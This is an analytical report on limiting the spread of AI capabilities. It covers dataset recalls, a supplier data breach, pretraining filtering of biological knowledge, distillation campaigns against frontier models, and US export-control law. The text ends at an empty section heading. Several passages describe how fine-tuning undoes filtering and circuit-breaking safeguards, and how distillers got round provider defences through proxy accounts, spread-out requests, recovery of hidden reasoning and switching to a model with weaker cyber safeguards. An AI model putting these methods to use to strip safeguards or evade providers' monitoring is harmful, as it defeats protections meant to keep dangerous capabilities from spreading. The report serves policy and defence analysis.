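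Progress also comes unevenly, which the average rate does not show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older network design with the transformer, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla rule. A year's lead is worth far more than the average if it includes such an idea, and less if it consists of small refinements. The gains also depend on the size of the training run. At very small scales, all the innovations the study tested improved efficiency only about eightfold over the older design, so a well-equipped laboratory gets more out of the same paper than a hobbyist.

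Compute has mattered more than methods at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the techniques that all developers share from those particular to one company. The training compute of the best models in its data rose almost 5,000-fold, far more than either kind of technique contributed. Both kinds mattered much more for small models that reach modest performance with little compute. This is awkward for non-proliferation, because keeping methods secret would do less to hold back a rival with plenty of chips than someone who needs an inexpensive model.

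### Why some ideas are rediscovered quickly

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by its size, who has access to it, the medium it exists in, how observable it is, how easily it transfers to other systems, and its shelf life. Size, access and medium mainly affect how easily an insight leaks. Someone can explain a new prompt format in a few sentences, while a custom training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code. A small team can keep some techniques to itself, but others are useful only if engineers across the company apply them. The same training recipe may exist as code, in documents and in its developers' memories, which gives a thief several ways to get it.

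Whether competitors rediscover an algorithm depends more on whether they can tell it exists, because they look harder for something they know is there. The release of o1 gave rivals something to aim for, whereas a trick that only makes training cheaper may leave no sign in the finished model. A technique that improves many kinds of model is also more likely to be rediscovered, because it attracts more people to the problem.

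The cost of checking a guess also matters. OpenAI researchers published an influential rule for dividing a training budget in January 2020, and DeepMind's paper corrected it 26 months later. The correction was simple to state and gave a threefold saving, but finding it meant training many models of different sizes, and nothing in GPT-3's behaviour showed that OpenAI could have spent its budget better. Another company may have found the better rule sooner and kept it secret, and outsiders would have had no way to know.

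These differences limit what a developer gains by not publishing. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. It judges that both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. It also estimates that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the research behind it, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months.

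## Whether training data can be withdrawn or withheld

Competitors can rediscover a training method by themselves, but to obtain a dataset they have to collect the data again, buy it or copy it. This sometimes makes data easier to control than algorithms, depending largely on whether the data is already public when someone tries to restrict it.

### Recalling a public dataset

Some of the best-documented recalls involve pictures of people. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of faces for training face recognition, and DukeMTMC was video from Duke University for testing software that follows people from camera to camera. Their creators took both datasets offline in April 2019 after an investigation criticised how they had collected the images.

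In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets, a third that stayed online, or material derived from them. In a 20 percent sample, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the sample is representative, researchers used the two datasets roughly 270 and 365 times in the first full year after their withdrawal. The true numbers may be higher, because they could not find every derivative and mostly did not examine use outside published research.

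MS-Celeb-1M was still available from Academic Torrents and Archive.org. DukeMTMC's creators had apparently removed the original everywhere, since Peng and colleagues found no surviving copy, but this did little to stop the use of the data. Researchers used derived datasets instead, such as a set of pictures of individual pedestrians cropped from the video, and two of these were still online with the original images. A blog post, *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), cites a count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derived datasets.

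Trained models also outlast the data, because deleting photographs does not change the weights of models already trained on them. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the repositories kept this restriction. The other 18 released their models under licences that permit commercial use.

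A recall can still work by persuasion if the creators say clearly that nobody should use the data and journals then refuse papers that use it. Neither of these recalls was a fair test of that. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and a creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the rules on research with human subjects, but not through the dataset's official channels. Use of a recalled dataset may also fade with time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 found earlier, though it relied on simple web searches and may have missed some.

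Some critics of public datasets oppose recalls altogether. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-400M, a huge public collection of captioned images, found serious problems with how its makers had released it, but argued that retraction was the wrong remedy. Large companies keep similar collections private, so outsiders can rarely examine them. A recall mostly stops people who look for the data at its official address, including auditors.

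### Stealing a private dataset

An AI company's private training data may also be stored on the computers of firms that help make it. Mercor, a startup, recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a security breach, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

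The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. They used a maintainer's compromised credentials to publish two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor said the attack had affected thousands of companies.

Reports of what the thieves took go well beyond what Mercor has confirmed. Alger (2026), in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*, describes material on a leak site, including Slack data, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The thieves reportedly took four terabytes in all, including source code and database records. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), a machine-written entry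 in an incident monitor, also lists contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers. It reports at least seven class-action lawsuits.

It is less certain whether the AI companies lost their own secrets. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of their unannounced projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) raises the possibility that the breach exposed training methods too. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but began investigating whether the thieves had obtained its proprietary training data.

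Even a small amount of expert-written training data could be valuable to a rival. The questions show which skills a developer is trying to improve, and the marking instructions show what it considers a good answer. A supplier that works for several leading developers holds this information for all of them, so none of them can protect it by securing only its own machines.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

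A developer can also remove documents on a dangerous subject before the main stage of training, a practice called pretraining filtering. The model then never learns the dangerous knowledge, whereas a model trained to refuse still has it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses out of a language model's training data. They had a language model extract telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched every document in the training set for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents passed without further checks. Those with two or more of the terms went to a small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, which estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted material. The researchers discarded documents that scored above a threshold. The filtering took less than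 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4 percent of the main training set and included a good deal of harmless science.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. They tested the models on questions about published biology, as a proxy for weapons knowledge. When the questions came without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

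To test whether the effect of filtering would last, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier defences, which developers add after training, had typically failed within a few hundred. One of these defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, but the same training did not give the filtered models any knowledge of the missing subject.

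Ten thousand training steps are still cheap to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of that length would cost about $50. They assume that it would restore the lost knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues do not claim. Even if the attack took ten times as long, it would cost only about $500.

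Suitable text may be harder to get than computing time. The text O'Brien and colleagues used for the attack is part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. An attacker who can download a ready-made collection, or train on another model's answers, avoids most of that expense.

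Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what it had never learned. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. A person with a search engine could find the same passage, though, so the model's help may add little.

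### What fine-tuning restored in biological models

Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, and their developers often release the weights. Evo 2, for example, is trained on DNA, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. This excluded all viruses that infect humans.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how easily someone could reverse this. They fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters on several species from one group of related viruses and tested it on a species they had held back. Within 50 steps, or less than an hour on one Nvidia H100 processor, the model predicted that species' sequences about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Fine-tuning helped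 less when they held back a whole genus, the next larger grouping. It brought only a modest improvement after 1,000 steps in one virus family and no significant improvement after 2,000 steps in another.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model could predict the effects of mutations on a virus, measured by the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect match. About 29 hours of processor time raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. This was close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses, but the correlation is weak, so neither model predicted the effects well. Evo 2 may have had some of this ability from the start, since the researchers got predictions comparable to those of an unfiltered model by fitting a simple formula to its internal activity, without changing the weights.

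Black, Hanke and colleagues (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025) also improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on viruses excluded from its training data. But neither study had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure how much the filter had reduced the model's abilities. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own models, using ESM-2's design, with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

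Their filter made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left most other performance almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size but was uneven across virus families, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed. In the largest model, the ability to predict mutations fell sharply for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly at all for the family that includes influenza.

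Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. Restoring the largest model took three to six times as much computing as restoring one about a fifth of its size. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if it rises in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger would still cost less than $10,000.

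GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering training data slows or deters attackers but does not stop them when the model weights and the removed data are both public. It also warns that language models can now help people remove such safeguards, so a lack of skill may not hold attackers back for long.

### Tiered access to new biological data

The fine-tuning attacks worked because the missing data was easy to find. Wei and colleagues collected more than 10 million distinct sequences from viruses found in humans, all from a public database. Nobody can withdraw those sequences now. But laboratory measurements of what a virus does are much scarcer. For their tests, they used 16 sets of experiments covering about 156,000 mutations, and only 369 records of how deadly influenza strains were in mice. New experiments could therefore add a lot to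 what a model can learn, and their results can still be controlled.

A laboratory that has just produced new experimental data holds the only copy. Its funder can make secure storage a condition of the grant, and database operators can check who is asking before releasing the data. Anyone refused access has to repeat the experiments, which takes equipment, samples and skilled people.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, according to how much it could add to dangerous capabilities, such as designing a more transmissible virus. Restrictions would become stricter with each level. Jaspreet Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where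 downloads cannot be traced. She adds that developers have no expert guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

Maiwald and colleagues' findings give this approach some support. Their models mostly needed data from a particular virus family to become good at predicting its sequences, so withholding that data could have a real and fairly narrow effect. The protection would be incomplete, because when they fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it regained between a third and nearly two thirds of its lost ability to predict viral mutations, depending on the test.

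It is hard to decide how much data to restrict. Jaime Yassif of NTI, an American security nonprofit, favours tiered access to the very large datasets that scientists will generate in the coming years, but considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or biological data more broadly. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) presents managed access partly as a benefit to researchers, because American biological data is now scattered across systems that do not work together.

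Restrictions could also do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports tiered controls in principle but asks how they would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when researchers everywhere needed data on a new and dangerous virus. A workable scheme would need a way to release data within hours and someone with the authority to do it. Other countries would also have to take part, since a laboratory elsewhere could run similar experiments and publish the results.

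### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Advanced virology fits that description fairly well, because much of it is in specialist papers with distinctive vocabulary that software can search for. Filtering has been much less successful against general tendencies such as toxic language, and some models trained without toxic text were even easier to provoke into producing it.

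O'Brien and colleagues did not test hacking, but filtering training data seems much less suited to it. Breaking into a computer system requires reading code, understanding networks and working out why a program fails, and software engineers need the same skills. A developer could discard descriptions of known attacks, but removing the underlying ability would mean discarding much of the data that makes the model useful for programming. The model would also become worse at helping people find flaws in order to fix them.

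A model can also learn hacking through practice, without documents. When it attacks a test system, the developer can find out within seconds or minutes whether the attack worked, and can train the model on its successes. Z.ai used this kind of practice to improve GLM-5.3. Virology lacks such quick feedback, because someone has to grow and test a virus in a laboratory to learn whether a predicted change works.

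Many of the facts most useful to an attacker also do not exist yet when the model is trained. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had just published. No filter on the model's training data could have removed those fixes, and keeping them secret would have left the browser's users exposed.

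## Copying a model through its answers

A developer that needs expert-written training data can pay specialists for it, as Mercor's customers do. It can also ask a competitor's model the same questions and train on the answers, which is usually much cheaper. Even perfect security for the weights doesn't prevent this if the competitor sells access to the model, because every reply is a sample of what the model can do.

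Companies routinely use distillation on their own models. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones. The dispute is about developers that distil someone else's model against its terms of service.

### Training on another model's answers

The developer sends a large set of prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers. It throws out the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, to produce the rest. For a single prompt and answer, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

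L(θ) = −∑ₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and θ is the student's weights. The student assigns probability p to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far, and ∑ₜ adds up the terms for all positions. With natural logarithms, a token the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave 0.9 adds only 0.1. Software adjusts θ to lower the average loss over all the stored answers, as in training on human text.

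The original technique, which Google researchers published in 2015, uses more information. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains, the student learns to match the teacher's full output distribution, meaning the probability the teacher gave to every possible token:

L(θ) = −∑ₜ ∑ᵥ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The symbol v stands for each token in the vocabulary in turn, and q is the teacher's probability for that token. If the teacher gives two tokens almost equal probability, the student learns to do the same. Outsiders can rarely use this version, because commercial services usually return the chosen tokens and at most a few of the probabilities.

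Neither version gives the student the teacher's weights. The student may have a different size and design, and it learns only what the prompts bring out. A different attack tries to extract the weights through an interface, and it has recovered much less. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the internal state consists of 1,024 numbers, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however large the vocabulary, and enough replies reveal that number. The researchers confirmed that the internal state has 1,024 numbers in ada and 2,048 in babbage, and estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries. They did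 not recover the earlier layers, which perform most of the model's computation.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. OpenAI said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI also described "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, Taipei Times (2026) reported. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

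Anthropic published numbers eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter of 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Euronext (2026), which carried another Reuters report. The largest figures came in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All the counts in this table are Anthropic's own minimum figures:

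| Developer | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. The exchanges were also of different kinds. Alibaba allegedly sent prompts designed to collect Claude's reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed its replies off as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Z.ai mostly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

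China has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). When American officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official quoted by Reuters in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

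Outsiders have confirmed the practice but apparently not the numbers. For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, separately reviewed dozens of papers and found military and public-security uses of Chinese models partly distilled from Western ones.

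None of this shows who was behind the accounts Anthropic counted. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with corroboration from industry partners, but outsiders cannot inspect those records. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and has campaigned for the chip restrictions that its findings support. Its account is detailed and fits the published Chinese research, so these are not reasons to dismiss it. But outsiders have mainly Anthropic's word for the exact totals and for which companies were responsible.

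### Where the defences fail

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer who wants to copy it must first get access through someone else. Proxy services provide this access by opening accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or by using keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic now requires holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those who fail, but the services replace the banned accounts. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

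Limits on account usage fail for the same reason. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A strict limit might catch that, since it comes to as many as about 850 exchanges per account. But Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, so any limit low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary customers.

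A provider can instead look for accounts that act together. Anthropic found accounts with identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also found variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. Proxy services make coordinated accounts harder to detect by mixing the developer's prompts with unrelated customers' requests. Forwarded conversations are even harder to recognise, because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Toner warns that many measures against distillation will also flag legitimate use, so a provider that tightens its filters risks losing customers.

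Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training a copy, because a student model learns much more from the intermediate steps than from the final result. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of the reasoning and encrypts the original. It reports that several developers recovered hidden reasoning anyway. One of them tested more than 12,000 requests, nearly all of which failed, and then used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since restricted what new accounts can change in a conversation. Even if this restriction works, customers still receive answers, and a student model can learn from those.

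A developer can avoid all of these checks by buying recorded conversations. Some intermediaries save their customers' questions and Claude's replies, then sell the records. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such records, and that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect them itself. The customers may not have known, and by the time a developer buys the records, the provider has no suspicious requests left to block.

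A provider can also decline to answer questions on a dangerous subject, which worked for Anthropic in at least one case. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai reportedly tried to collect answers to hacking exercises from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its cyber safeguards, and turned to another American company's leading model. Z.ai used an older Claude model mainly to grade the results. Fable's safeguards did not keep Z.ai from getting the capability, because the other company's safeguards were weaker. Anthropic's own research, which it describes only briefly, also suggests that general reasoning carries over, so a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills from answers that contain little about those subjects. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

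The surest defence is to keep a model from the public. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use. But a developer that restricts access this way gives up most of the income that pays for developing the model.

### Law and policy

American law does not clearly prohibit distillation. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, explains that copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers generally have no protection. Trade-secret law is hard to apply because the provider gives the answers to anyone who pays. However, one appeals court has held that gathering public data on an otherwise infeasible scale can be improper, in a case where a hacker used a program to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Contracts work better, since the large providers forbid customers to train competing models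 on their answers. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that buys conversation records from a broker may never have accepted the provider's terms.

Enforcement is also difficult. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) notes that American prosecutors can rarely reach suspects abroad, and that a company suing for trade secret theft would struggle to prove that particular answers produced a rival's capability.

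The US government has so far mostly issued warnings and proposals. In an April 2026 White House memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns, science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that such campaigns let foreign companies release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed it, but in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to enact it. As of mid-October, the government had not put any developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning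 Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

Lawmakers have not yet settled what they want to stop. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that a bill from 22 October would have NIST, the federal standards institute, define distillation attacks with industry and write voluntary standards against them. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that the term is a mistake, because fraudulent accounts and the recovery of hidden reasoning are abuses of a service, and a law against "distillation" could catch the many American researchers and open-model developers who use the technique legitimately. Tiwari's proposal largely avoids this problem because it would have Congress regulate the method and scale of extraction.

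### How much distillation explains

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, even though their developers have far fewer chips. Anthropic says the developers' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, and points to the developers' own inventiveness and other kinds of theft.

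The boldest estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, the institute estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, as if the Chinese companies had four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 16 times China's computing power, which alone should leave China about 13 months behind, but that the actual lag is six and a half months.

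These figures are consistent with each other. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, and if better methods are worth another factor of 2.8, effective compute grows about 14-fold. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would lag by almost 13 months and one with a quarter by about six, so the result depends heavily on the chip gap. Just Security cites a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent. With that ratio of about five to one, the lag would be seven or eight months, leaving almost no difference for distillation to explain. National totals are also a crude guide to what individual developers have. And attributing the whole difference to distillation gives no credit to the Chinese developers' own research, which 80,000 Hours itself praises.

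*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) discusses a case of distillation in which smaller Qwen models learned from the answers of DeepSeek's R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Distillation saved a great deal of computing for the larger Qwen models, though far more on some tests than on others. About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. *Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it. It adds that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

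Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks even this overstates how much copying helps. He works at the AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' answers. In his account, those answers mostly give a model a start, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that software can check and learns from its successes. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason this way without other models' answers, though less efficiently. If American companies cut off access, Chinese developers could pay experts in China to write the examples.

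Beren is probably right that imitation alone does not produce a leading model. But he also says that reinforcement learning depends on varied practice problems and reliable grading, and Anthropic's reports describe developers using Claude for both. DeepSeek allegedly had it grade answers, and Alibaba had it help build practice environments. Losing access to Claude would therefore slow reinforcement learning too. Developers would still need their own chips for reinforcement learning, as Anthropic acknowledges when it argues that chip controls also limit distillation.

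The blog Interconnected argued that independent companies distil because they lack data, while those inside large technology groups can draw on data from the group's other businesses. Anthropic has since named Alibaba, one of the largest such groups, as the heaviest user of distillation. If that is correct, having plenty of data does not remove the incentive to distil.

Open-weight models are now good teachers too. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to rely increasingly on these models, which may be easier to distil because anyone can modify them. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A developer that loses access to Claude can do the same. Its teacher would be some months behind the best closed models, but the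 developer could run it without an account that might be banned.

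## What governments can legally keep from being published or exported

Only a government can forbid an AI company to share what it has made. The US government does this mainly through export controls, which require a licence to send certain items abroad. The Commerce Department gets its current export control powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out the detailed rules in its Export Administration Regulations.

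### Why publication takes information out of the rules

The regulations cover "technology" and "software" as well as physical goods. Technology means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, so a chip's design can need a licence just as the chip does. Emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export. So does showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States (a "deemed export"), unless that person is a permanent resident.

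The rules generally do not cover published information. Under section 734.7 of the regulations, technology or software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example at an open conference, in a library or on a public website. A scientist can send a manuscript to a foreign journal without a licence if she intends it to be published. A separate section exempts research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, provided they have not accepted secrecy restrictions.

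An owner can therefore usually remove information from export control by publishing it. If a training method were on the control list, a company would need a licence to email it to one engineer in Shanghai, but not to post it on its website for everyone. Excluding published information still makes sense, because a licence requirement achieves little once anyone can read the information, and without the exclusion, officials would have to approve ordinary science.

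A few other American laws restrict publication itself. The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, which leaves out most of what a private laboratory discovers with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapon designs no matter who worked them out, but AI has no equivalent statute. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the order was constitutional.

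### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it online and it soon spread abroad. Customs officers investigated Zimmermann for about three years, until prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The controls did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the software from it.

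Two lawsuits then tested whether the government could require a licence for publishing code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written and a paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence at their own discretion, without a firm deadline, and the applicant could not challenge the refusal in court.

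The judges called their holding narrow, although the decision is often cited as establishing that code is speech. They did not hold that all software is expressive and left open the status of object code, the form of a program that machines run and people can barely read. The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before it could do so, and the case ended in 2003 without a final answer.

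Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export the printed chapter containing such code, but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed, without deciding whether the old ones were lawful.

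The rules that followed let people publish encryption source code online, and today only those who publish non-standard methods have to notify the government. But the courts did not force this change, and a future government could try to reverse it.

Under the two cases, AI research papers have the strongest protection, because they exist only to communicate ideas. Training code is in a similar position to Bernstein's program. Model weights are harder to defend as speech, because nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers, and people share them mostly for what they do. A court that followed *Junger* might still protect weights to some degree, but would probably give the government more room to restrict them. American courts have not settled the question.

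### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly in its last week in office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued on 13 January 2025, was mostly about chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second during training, so a developer would need to run about 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach the threshold.

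The rule did not apply to open weights. Commerce treated them as published, and judged that the benefits of letting developers release them outweighed the risks at that time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since foreign buyers could already download something better. So a developer could have published the weights of a model above the threshold without a licence, but would have needed one to send them privately to many foreign customers.

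The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Even if the rule had survived, its threshold would have quickly become outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, and would need no licence. The rule also controlled a model's weights but not its answers, so it would not have stopped a foreign competitor from distilling the model.

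### China's control on recommendation algorithms

China also restricts the export of some algorithms. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries added technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. The American government was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, and the app's recommendation algorithm accounted for much of its value. After the change, ByteDance needed the Chinese government's permission to include the algorithm in a sale.

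This gave Beijing leverage because ByteDance had never published the algorithm. A general description of how recommendation systems work could not replace the code, the trained models and the engineers who maintained them. The control could hold up the sale of this algorithm, though it could not keep other companies from building good recommendation systems of their own.

### The June 2026 directive

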